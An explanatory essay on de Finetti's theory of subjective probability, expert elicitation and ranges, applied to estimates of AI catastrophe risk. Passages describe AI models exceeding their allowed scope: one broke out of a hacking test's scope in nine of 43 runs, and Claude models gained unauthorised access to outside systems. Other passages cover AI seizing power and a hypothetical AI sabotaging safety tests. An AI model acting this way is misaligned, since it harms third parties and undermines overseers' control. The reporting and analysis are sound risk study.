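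The engineer has a distribution of belief about the proportion s/N for each urn size. By Helly's theorem, a result from analysis, we can choose a sequence of ever larger urns for which these distributions converge to a limit, F. Her probability for the short sequence is the same for every urn size, so it also equals the average in the limit.

### What θ and F mean

In the theorem, θ is the long-run proportion of valves that fail, and F is the engineer's distribution of belief about that proportion. Nobody can observe an infinite series of valves, but F is very close to her distribution of belief about the proportion of failures among the next 10,000, which can be counted. With the F above, she gives a probability of about one half each to a proportion near 3% and a proportion near 33%.

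Her bets on short runs also determine F. Her probability that the first valve fails is the average of θ, her probability that the first two fail is the average of θ², and so on. An interviewer could in principle work out the whole of F from these averages without mentioning θ.

The theorem also explains why people with different opinions often end up agreeing, and this agreement makes a probability look like a fact about the world. Suppose two engineers consider only two values of θ, 3% and 33%. One gives 33% a weight of a tenth, so her probability that the first valve fails is 6%. The other gives it nine tenths, so his probability is 30%. They then watch ten valves, and three fail. That result is about 100 times as probable if θ is 33% as it is if θ is 3%, so both engineers now put most of their weight on 33%. Their probabilities that the next valve fails are now about 31% and 33%.

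Caves and colleagues point out that this agreement requires only that both people judge the series exchangeable and that neither rules out in advance the proportion that turns up. On this view, what a believer in chance calls discovering the true probability is people's forecasts converging as they share more evidence.

### An event that can happen only once

In the worked example, the probability of the first event is

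½ × 3% + ½ × 33% = 18%.

If the event happens, the expert should revise her weights from equal to 11 to 1, because the event was 11 times as probable under 33% as under 3%. Her probability for the next event is then 11/12 × 33% + 1/12 × 3%, or about 30.5%.

Other experts might also give 18% to the first event but have a different F, and they would learn differently:

| Weights in F | First event | Next event, if the first happened | Next event, if it did not |
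|---|---|---|---|
| All on 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Half on 3%, half on 33% | 18% | 30.5% | 15.3% |
| 82% on 0%, 18% on 100% | 18% | 100% | 0% |

The expert who puts all her weight on 18% is certain about the long-run frequency, so one more case doesn't change her probability. The expert who considers only 0% and 100% thinks that either every such event will happen or none will, and he would know which after a single case. The rise in an expert's probability after one occurrence always equals the variance of θ divided by its average. In the middle row this is 0.0225/0.18, or 12.5 percentage points.

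For a single event, these differences disappear. All three experts would pay $18 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Scoring rules can't distinguish them either, because the expected Brier penalty for any report depends only on the average of θ. The shape of F affects only how a person would learn from similar cases.

This applies to the expert who was torn between 3% and 33%. Humanity can go extinct only once. If she gives the two figures equal weight, her personal probability of extinction is 18%, and she should accept the same bets on it as someone who simply says 18%. Giving two figures instead of one adds something only if there are similar cases she would learn from.

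She may instead mean that the risk is 3% if a certain safety technique works and 33% if it doesn't. Those are conditional probabilities, which she could express as the prices of called-off bets. In that case she is unsure whether the technique works, and engineers may be able to find that out.

### When the series is short

The theorem requires a series that could continue forever, and it can fail for one that must end. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both. Red then black has the same probability as black then red, one half, so the draws are exchangeable. But no F can reproduce these probabilities. Two reds are impossible, so the average of θ² would have to be zero, which would require all the weight to be on θ = 0. But two blacks are also impossible, which would require all the weight to be on θ = 1.

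The formula fails because, when we average over θ, drawing a red ball either raises the probability of another red or leaves it unchanged, whatever F is. In this urn, drawing a red ball makes another red impossible. The two draws also cannot be the start of a longer exchangeable series. At least two of any three draws must match in colour, but exchangeability would require this person to give every matching pair a probability of zero.

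The difficulty shrinks as the series gets longer. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that if k events begin an exchangeable series of n, and each trial has c possible outcomes, the distribution of those k events is within a distance of 2ck/n of some mixture of the kind in de Finetti's formula. This distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, 2024). For yes-or-no events c is 2, so the two probabilities of any event differ by at most 2k/n.

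For five valves from a batch of 1,000, the formula is therefore accurate to within one percentage point. For five from a batch of 20, it is guaranteed only to within 50 points, which is too loose to be of practical use. Diaconis and Freedman also showed that no general bound can shrink faster than k/n. An expert who can think of only a few similar cases therefore can't use the theorem to justify talk of an unknown chance, even if she considers those cases exchangeable.

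### Asking about things people can observe

The theorem suggests a better way to interview experts. Suppose an interviewer wants to know the engineer's F. He could ask her to draw a curve showing how probable she finds each value of the "true failure rate", but nobody will ever observe that rate, and she may have no clear idea of what she is drawing. Instead he can ask two questions about valves:

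- What is the probability that the first valve fails? (18%)
- If it does fail, what is the probability that the second fails too? (30.5%)

The first answer, 18%, is the average of θ. Multiplying the two answers gives 5.49%, the average of θ². Subtracting 0.18² leaves a variance of 0.0225, so the standard deviation of θ is 15 percentage points. The interviewer has learned the centre and spread of F from the engineer's answers about valves alone.

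Two answers don't determine the shape of F. Many statisticians would fit a beta distribution, one of a convenient family of smooth curves between 0 and 1. In the one that matches these answers, the engineer's experience counts as about one failure in five and a half earlier tests. But an F with half its weight on 3% and half on 33% gives the same two answers. We can distinguish them by asking for the probability that the third valve fails if the first two do. It is about 40% under the beta distribution and about 33% under the two-point F.

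With this method, the interviewer can also score the answers with a proper scoring rule after the tests, which he could never do for a curve over θ.

*Experiences in Elicitation* (Kadane and Wolfson, 1998) recommends this approach as good practice, with experts asked only about observable quantities, both before and after supposing that certain data had come in. *Prior Knowledge Elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods statisticians have developed since, some of which ask about parameters and some about observables. Asking about observables gives the interviewer more work, because the answers have to be translated back into a distribution, and several distributions may fit. There is also less reason to avoid asking about parameters that can be measured, like the boiling point of a liquid.

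Survey questions about AI can follow the same rule by asking about events, as in "How probable is it that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100?" The question "How probable is it that the true risk exceeds 10%?" is about a parameter, and no future observation could settle a bet on its value.

### What "probability does not exist" denies

De Finetti rejected chance but kept personal probability. His slogan has often misled people about this, but the rest of the passage is clearer. In the preface, as quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, he then lists other beliefs that people have had to give up, including the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. *Making better sense of quantum mechanics* (2018) quotes the continuation, in which he calls probability a misconception "if regarded as something endowed with some kind of objective existence".

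The Italian statistician Eugenio Regazzini interprets the slogan as a challenge. In *A Conversation with Eugenio Regazzini* (2012), he explains that, for de Finetti, anyone who gives probability an objective meaning should prove that such a probability exists, and that pointing to a long-run frequency does not prove it.

Spiegelhalter concludes from the theorem that we don't need to decide whether objective chances are real, because a person who judges events exchangeable should act as if such chances produced them. He makes an exception for subatomic events, and he allows that roulette wheels, shuffled cards, gas molecules and the inheritance of genes behave so regularly that we might speak of "the" probability. Everywhere else, including in climate and catastrophe models, he thinks probabilities express people's judgement rather than estimate a true value.

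Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects that this turns probability into a convenient fiction. Costa argues that for de Finetti, probability is the logic of coherent belief, and a rational person can't choose to do without it.

Costa is right about de Finetti's view of the rules, but the objection confuses chance with belief. Spiegelhalter treats the chance behind the events as a useful fiction, while his account of the theorem begins with a person's real beliefs. The two are easy to confuse in his closing aphorism, that probability probably doesn't exist but it is often useful to act as if it did, because it uses one word for both. De Finetti himself called part of his theory a fiction. The philosopher Donald Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, quotes him as saying that exact numerical degrees of belief are a "very fruitful" fiction,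 which people need to apply mathematics to rough opinions.

In *Why probability probably doesn't exist*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asks why anyone should single out probability, since straight lines and angles don't exist either. He argues that all of them belong to mathematical models that people use to describe the world. This is a fair point about models, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the chance of a single event. A surveyor can check a model by measuring the corner of a field again, but nobody can check the chance of an AI catastrophe that way.

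### The case for real chances

Many philosophers and physicists think that de Finetti went too far in insisting on only one kind of probability. Ramsey accepted two. Gillies gives the example of a uranium atom that may decay within a year. Its probability of decaying looks as objective as its mass, and people can calculate that probability from quantities in a physics textbook.

Caves and colleagues use roulette to defend de Finetti's position. An ordinary player gives each of the 37 numbers a probability of 1/37. Another player, who has measured the ball's position and speed, gives some numbers much higher probabilities than others. Neither has the true probability, because in a deterministic world complete information would make every probability 0 or 1. The argument is persuasive for roulette, but it does not settle the case of the uranium atom, where most physicists think that even complete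 information would leave the outcome open. Caves and colleagues take quantum probabilities to be degrees of belief as well, which is a minority view.

Believers in chance also ask what justifies judging events exchangeable. Suppose 50 valves hold and then the next 50 all fail. Someone who judged them exchangeable, with an F spread evenly from 0 to 1, would give the next valve a 50% probability of failing, the same as if the holds and failures had come in random order. A sensible engineer would suspect that something had changed. De Finetti could reply that she never considered the valves exchangeable, because she always gave some probability to such a change. This reply keeps her coherent, but it also shows that the theorem can't be used to decide when a judgement of exchangeability is wise.

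In 1980 the American philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule, the Principal Principle, that connects chance with personal probability. If a person knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no information that bypasses the chance (such as a reliable report from the future), her personal probability should also be x:

P(E | the chance of E is x) = x.

Someone who doesn't know the chance must then average over the possibilities. If she thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, her personal probability is 18%, just as it was for de Finetti. But Lewis thinks one of those figures could correctly describe the world, even though the event can happen only once, while de Finetti thinks the only thing left to find out is whether the catastrophe happens.

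Some believers in chance think this disagreement makes no practical difference. One of them, quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), argues that if we are going to act as if physical probabilities exist, we lose nothing practical by assuming that they do. He also concedes that people can measure them only with the help of personal probabilities.

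His argument is strong for a long series of valves or patients but much weaker for a single event, because the theorem then doesn't determine a chance that we could act on. Every distribution F with an average of 18% fits the expert's beliefs equally well, including one that puts all its weight on 18% and one that allows only 0% and 100%. Physics gives a chance of decay for a single uranium atom, but no comparable theory gives a chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone who believes that such a chance exists would still have to rely on experts' personal probabilities to estimate it.

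## Should an unsure expert give one number, a range or something else?

Most experts who give a probability of AI catastrophe don't show how they reached it. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He used six steps to estimate the probability of one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently take control from humanity by 2070.

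| Step | Probability, if all earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
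| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities after the first is the price of a called-off bet, so under the rules of probability he can multiply the probabilities together. He gives step 1 a probability of 65%, so a ticket that pays $80 if step 1 happens is worth $52 to him. He gives step 2 a probability of 80% if step 1 happens, so he can then spend the $80 on a ticket that pays $100 if step 2 happens too. In total, he has spent $52 on a bet that pays $100 only if both steps happen, so his probability for both is 52%.

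Carlsmith called the final figure highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. By May 2022 it had risen above 10%. When he later moved to Anthropic, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, this time without a deadline.

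The number of steps may also bias the answer. People hesitate to give any step 95% or 99%, so each extra step tends to push the product down. When estimating a later step, they also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith recognised both problems and tried a version with three steps, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. He thought this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

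*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the steps frame the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when an expert could instead ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose five things must go right to reach that state, and an expert gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones have gone right. The probability that all five go right is only about 33%. An expert who thinks this way may arrive at a much higher risk than one who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to disaster, although a coherent expert would get the same answer either way.

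A group of superforecasters later worked through Carlsmith's six steps, and their medians in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but the group's median for the whole chain was 1%. The gap shows how much an estimate can depend on whether someone asks for the steps or the total. It doesn't prove that any forecaster was incoherent, because the product of the group's medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

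### Which average should a bettor use?

In 2022 a health economist argued in an entry to an essay contest on AI risk that experts had overlooked the uncertainty about each step, and that accounting for it made the risk much lower. The economist surveyed 42 people from online forums on the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. They gave probabilities for a chain of steps much like Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline and assuming that somebody builds the AI. A computer then generated 5,000 forecasts, each time picking a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplying the answers together.

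About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Their ordinary mean was 9.65%, but the author's best estimate was 1.6%, because he took the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converted the result back into a probability. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and one very small number can make it much smaller.

An expert's uncertainty about a chain of two steps can depend heavily on whether the steps' probabilities vary together. Suppose the expert thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two probabilities vary independently, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. If they rise and fall together, only 1% and 81% are possible.

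| | Mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 25% | 9% | 12.5% |
| Steps that rise and fall together | 41% | 9% | 17% |

Someone betting on the catastrophe must use the mean. With independent steps, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth $1, $9, $9 or $81, depending on which case is true, and the average is $25.

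An expert who used the geometric mean of the odds could suffer a sure loss. Suppose the two steps rise and fall together because both depend on whether a certain safety technique works. The risk is 1% if it works and 81% if it fails, and she considers these equally probable. She prices the ticket at $17, so an opponent buys one from her. He also sells her two tickets on the same catastrophe, one for $1 that is refunded if the technique fails and one for $81 that is refunded if it works. One of these always stands, and its payout cancels the payout on the ticket he bought. This leaves him $16 down if the technique works and $64 up if it fails. He then bets her $40 at even odds that it works, which leaves him $24 ahead in both cases. Pricing the ticket at $41 would have protected her.

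Readers of the essay made much the same objection. One described a game with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but nobody knows which. A player wins $80 if both land heads and otherwise loses $20. Her probability of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%, so she gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, and a player who relied on it would turn the game down.

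The essay took its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. If God tossed a coin to decide whether to make ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would be unsurprising, with a probability of about one half. The average number of civilisations is therefore a poor guide to whether there are any. But the probability of one half is an ordinary mean of the chance of an empty sky under each result of the toss: 100% if the coin landed one way and roughly 0% if it landed the other. The same reasoning applied to AI would lead to the ordinary mean of the probabilities.

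Mixing different people's answers lowered the result too. Suppose one respondent gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their own products are one in a million and 94%, which have a mean of 47%. If a computer picks one of the two people at random for each step, the mean product is only 2.6%. In the actual survey, the mean rose from 9.65% to about 17% when the author kept each person's answers together, although missing answers may explain some of the difference. So a bettor who trusted the respondents equally would have paid about $17 for the ticket, ten times the headline figure. (Whether a geometric mean is a good way to pool different people's probabilities is a separate question.)

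The author was right that the spread of possible worlds matters for planning, as his example of a house shows. A buyer learns that houses in the area have a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder then tells her that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else did. Her overall probability may still be 10%, but now she should find out who did the wiring before she spends money on insurance or repairs. By the same reasoning, he recommended more research into whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, because the answers to that question differed most between his low-risk and high-risk worlds.

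However, the survey could not measure how uncertain each respondent was. Someone who answers 50% may be sure that the risk is 50%, or may think it is either 1% or 99%, depending on a fact that researchers could discover. The 5,000 products reflected only how much the respondents disagreed.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

When Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, he implied a price at which he would buy a bet but no price at which he would sell one. De Finetti's theory rules this out, because he assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a detailed theory without it in 1991.

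In Walley's theory, an expert has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and she may refuse to trade at prices in between. If she would buy a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for up to $2, and sell it for $20 or more, her lower probability is 2% and her upper probability is 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests picturing her as a committee whose members each have precise, coherent probabilities. She buys or sells only when every member would accept the price.

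Suppose the committee has two members, who judge the three tickets on the first global catastrophe before 2100 as follows:

| | From AI | From another cause | From either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Second member | 20% | 3% | 23% |
| She buys for up to | $2 | $3 | $10 |
| She sells for at least | $20 | $8 | $23 |

She would pay a total of $5 for separate tickets on the two causes, but $10 for a single ticket covering either cause. Someone willing to both buy and sell at these prices would be certain to lose money. But to exploit her, an opponent would have to buy the two separate tickets from her, and she won't sell them for less than $28 together.

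Setting separate buying and selling prices would also protect an expert whose opinion drifts, as Carlsmith's did in 2021. If he had sold a ticket for $1 on a cheerful day and bought it back for $10 on a gloomy one, he would have lost $9 without learning anything. He would have avoided this by never buying above $1 or selling below $10. Still, his drift may mean only that he has trouble telling what his opinion is, which the encyclopedia distinguishes from having no precise opinion.

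An interviewer can test for the second condition by offering the expert a choice between $10 and the catastrophe ticket. If she has no preference because she thinks they are worth exactly the same, she will choose the cash once it is raised to $11. If she has no preference because she is undecided between 2% and 20%, the extra dollar won't change that.

The best-known argument for ranges comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV:

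| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people choose I over II and IV over III. If they simply want the best chance of winning, no single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Choosing I over II implies that they think red is more probable than blue. Yellow wins in both III and IV, so choosing IV implies that they think blue is more probable than red. But someone who judged each bet by its lowest probability of winning would make both choices.

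The experiment shows that people treat unknown proportions differently from known ones, but not that they should. Some may suspect that whoever is offering the bet has filled the urn to their disadvantage. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that a player can remove the uncertainty by flipping a fair coin and betting on blue if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This gives her a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains, the same as a bet on red. People who accept a bet on red but refuse bets on blue and on yellow are overlooking this.

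### What a range costs

A range often doesn't help with a decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if an AI accident happened. The measure is worth buying if the probability of the accident is above 10%. If an expert says 2% to 20%, the official in charge still can't tell whether to buy it. The official would need a further rule, such as acting on the upper figure out of caution, and reasonable people disagree about which rule to use.

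Someone with a range can also refuse a guaranteed profit. Suppose a trader offers the expert $11 for a catastrophe ticket, and she declines because she won't sell below $20. He then offers to sell her the same ticket for $9, and she declines because she won't pay more than $2. If she had accepted both offers, she would have made $2 whatever happened. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets in 2010 to argue that probabilities should be precise. She could adopt a rule that she must accept the second offer if she has refused the first, but then her choice would depend on an offer that can no longer affect her winnings. It is hard to see what she gains by refusing both, though this is less serious than a sure loss because she ends up no poorer than she began.

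New information can even make a range wider. Suppose the expert gives a range of 10% to 90% for the claim that a company has concealed a serious AI incident. A friend who knows the truth tosses a fair coin out of the expert's sight, so the expert's probability for heads is exactly 50%. The friend then tells the expert only whether the coin matches the truth, where a match means either heads and a concealed incident, or tails and no concealed incident.

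If they match, heads is as probable as the incident, so her probability for heads widens from 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. If they don't match, heads is as probable as there having been no incident, which again gives 10% to 90%. She therefore knows in advance that either message from her friend will replace her precise probability for heads with a vague one.

Philosophers call this dilation. Defenders of ranges reply that the endpoints leave out much of what the committee thinks. A member who gives the incident 30% will give heads 30% after one message and 70% after the other. These average 50%, as they should, so no member has reasoned badly. But this defence requires an expert to report the whole set of probabilities, and a survey would usually ask only for the endpoints.

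Ranges are also harder to score. If a tournament scored only the midpoint, an expert who believed 2% to 20% would get the same score for reporting 10% to 12%, and would have no reason to report the width honestly. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that a scoring rule for such forecasts must account for every distribution in the expert's set, while an ordinary rule deals with only one.

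### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a different way to report uncertainty. His brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, begins with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. You are about to roll it, and Lohn distinguishes three questions about the star:

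- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? You know that one side has a star, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3. This is the probability.
- Could a star come up? Only two sides certainly have no star, so the answer is 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility.

The answers differ because the roll involves both randomness and ignorance. Which side comes up is random, but the three hidden sides are already fixed and you don't know what is on them. Risk analysts call the randomness aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly epistemic. For example, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of one set of simulated crises. Experts who know that figure still don't know how a real crisis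 would unfold or how far leaders would defer to a machine.

Lohn would have experts divide 100% into three parts: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves the ignorance out. Two very different states of mind can then produce the same probability:

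| [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert thinks she knows everything relevant and that it points mostly against catastrophe, while the second knows almost nothing. Lohn is right that a policymaker who hears 25% would want to know which of them said it.

The formula for the probability is less convincing. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it might report [0.001, 0, 0.999]. The formula would make her probability 0.001/0.001, or 100%, although she has said she knows almost nothing. For [0, 0, 1], which represents complete ignorance, the formula gives no answer.

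The method also depends heavily on how an analyst interprets the experts. In one of Lohn's worked examples, two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. Suppose they are certain about the rest, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.2) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.8) |
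|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| First expert: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Belief and Plausibility are then both about 4%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is then 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

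Now suppose the experts meant that they were ignorant about the rest, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The triplets no longer conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and a Plausibility of 100%. The same two starting percentages have led to a Belief of 3%, 4% or 32%, so an analyst using this method would have to ask the experts what they meant by the rest.

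Belief can often serve as a buying price and Plausibility as a selling price. Someone who knew only what Lohn's die showed might pay up to $16.67 for a $100 ticket on the star and sell it for no less than $66.67. Walley's *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) treats belief functions, the mathematics behind Lohn's proposal, as a special kind of lower probability, and gives examples of common types of uncertainty that they cannot represent. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may no longer be limits on the probability after an analyst has combined conflicting experts' judgments. He also admits that the combination rules can produce paradoxes, and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities.

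He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. Those questions are useful even if nobody turns the answers into a triplet.

### The case for one number

On de Finetti's view, someone who bets on an ordinary die is ignorant too, because she doesn't know how it will land, and her probability of 1/6 expresses that ignorance. A single probability can do the same for the half-seen die. If she thinks each hidden side is as likely as not to have a star, she expects two and a half stars among the six sides, and her probability of rolling a star is about 42%. If she expects the hidden sides to be like the ones she has seen, her probability is 1/3, the same as Lohn's. The evidence is compatible with both answers, so her probability depends on her judgment of what the hidden sides are like.

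The other argument for one number is that people have to act. If the official deciding whether to buy the $1 billion safety measure buys it, she acts as though the probability of an accident were at least 10%. If she doesn't, she acts as though it were at most 10%. She can postpone the decision, but she goes without the measure in the meantime.

A single decision shows only which side of 10% she acted on, and she may have chosen that side without much conviction. This is a fair defense of ranges, but it weakens as she makes more decisions. Suppose she pays $1 billion for this measure, then refuses to pay $500 million for a second one that would give the same protection against a different accident she considers equally probable. She could have had the same protection for half the price. To avoid such waste, she needs to use the same figure for both decisions, even if she has little confidence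 in it.

An expert who advises on decisions should give one number. The remaining objection is that one number doesn't show how much the expert would change it given new evidence. For example, experts who all give 18% to the first in a series of events may give anything from 18% to 100% to the second if the first happens.

An estimate of AI catastrophe can move a long way on very little new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay from 2026, describes how its author's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. The author multiplies probabilities for 11 claims about AI, and the product rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Most of the increase came from a decision to discount that product less heavily. The author now gives it 40% weight and gives 60% to the superforecasters' median of 0.88%, but calls the 60% largely arbitrary. Giving the superforecasters 80% would have produced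 an estimate of 9%, and giving them 40% would have produced 26%.

A range of 9% to 26% or a sentence explaining the choice of weight would have made this clear to readers, but neither would show what evidence might change the author's mind. De Finetti's called-off bets can do that. Suppose two experts both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and both think researchers have a 25% chance of catching an AI system sabotaging safety tests within two years. The first would raise her estimate to 25% if that happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The second would move only to 11% or 9.7%. Weighted by that 25% chance, both sets of figures average about 10%, so both experts are coherent, and they would pay the same for a ticket today. But an official who could wait two years before making an expensive decision would have good reason to wait if she trusted the first expert, and almost none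 if she trusted the second.

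## Which AI outcomes belong to a series of like cases?

How much an expert can learn from past cases depends on which ones she considers exchangeable with the next, meaning that their order does not affect her probabilities. The share of failures among exchangeable cases is a guide to the next case, but if the order matters, she has to consider more than the count.

### Repeated runs of one test

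The clearest AI example is one model taking the same test many times. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

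Unless the set-up changed between runs, there is no reason to expect the seventh run to go differently from the thirty-first, so most people would judge the runs exchangeable. After 9 failures in 43 runs, someone who initially thought every failure rate equally probable would give a 44th run a probability of (9 + 1)/(43 + 2), or 22%, of failing in the same way.

That figure applies only to another run under the same conditions. AISI had left internet access on, which it no longer does by default, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. A run today would belong to a different series, and a session helping an office worker with a spreadsheet would differ even more.

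### Incidents and cyberattacks

Recorded AI incidents have much less in common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about a company publishing a document on its own risks. Counting this entry alongside a real break-in wouldn't help anyone predict either kind of event.

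Cyberattacks are more alike, and risk analysts already estimate how often they occur, how often they succeed and how much they cost. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the standard methods assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. An expert who expects AI to make attacks easier every year will consider a cluster of breaches more probable at the end of a decade than at the start, so the years are not exchangeable for her.

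Even when the cases are similar, someone has to decide which ones to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet, and found three. After discovering the fourth in a batch that the search had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

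Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mostly because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts from other activities. The first rate is more relevant to another cybersecurity test with possible internet access. But all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. A test from a different partner might therefore not belong in either series.

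### Ten years without the event

For an outcome that has never happened, all an expert can count is the years without it. Suppose she considers the years exchangeable and uses a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), to describe her beliefs about the long-run rate. She then reasons as if she had already seen the event in *a* earlier years and not seen it in *b* others. After *n* more years without the event, her probability for the next year is

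a / (a + b + n).

The results depend heavily on the distribution she starts with, which statisticians call her prior:

| Prior | First year | After 10 clean years | After 100 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The uniform prior gives every yearly rate θ between 0 and 1 the same weight. Ten clean years have probability (1 − θ)¹⁰, so she now weights each rate by that amount, and her probability for the eleventh year is the new average of θ:

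∫₀¹ θ(1 − θ)¹⁰ dθ / ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)¹⁰ dθ = (1/132) / (1/11) = 1/12, or 8.3%.

The prior decides the answer because a clean decade is likely under almost any low rate. Its probability is 90% if the yearly rate is 1% and 99.9% if the rate is 0.01%, so it shifts the odds between those two rates by a factor of only 1.1, although one is a hundred times the other. A clean decade is strong evidence only against high rates, such as 20% a year, which would make it only 11% probable. The uniform prior puts most of its weight on high rates, so the decade cuts its estimate from 50% to 8.3%. Beta(1, 99) puts very little weight on them, so its estimate barely changes.

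The uniform prior represents a strong opinion, though people often choose it because it sounds neutral. Before the decade begins, it gives a 91% probability to at least one event in the ten years, compared with 9% under Beta(1, 99). Hardly anyone believes a global catastrophe is 91% likely within a decade. The uniform prior's answers also depend on the unit of time. After ten years without an event, the expert's probability of an event in the next ten is 48% if she counts in years and 33% if she counts in decades.

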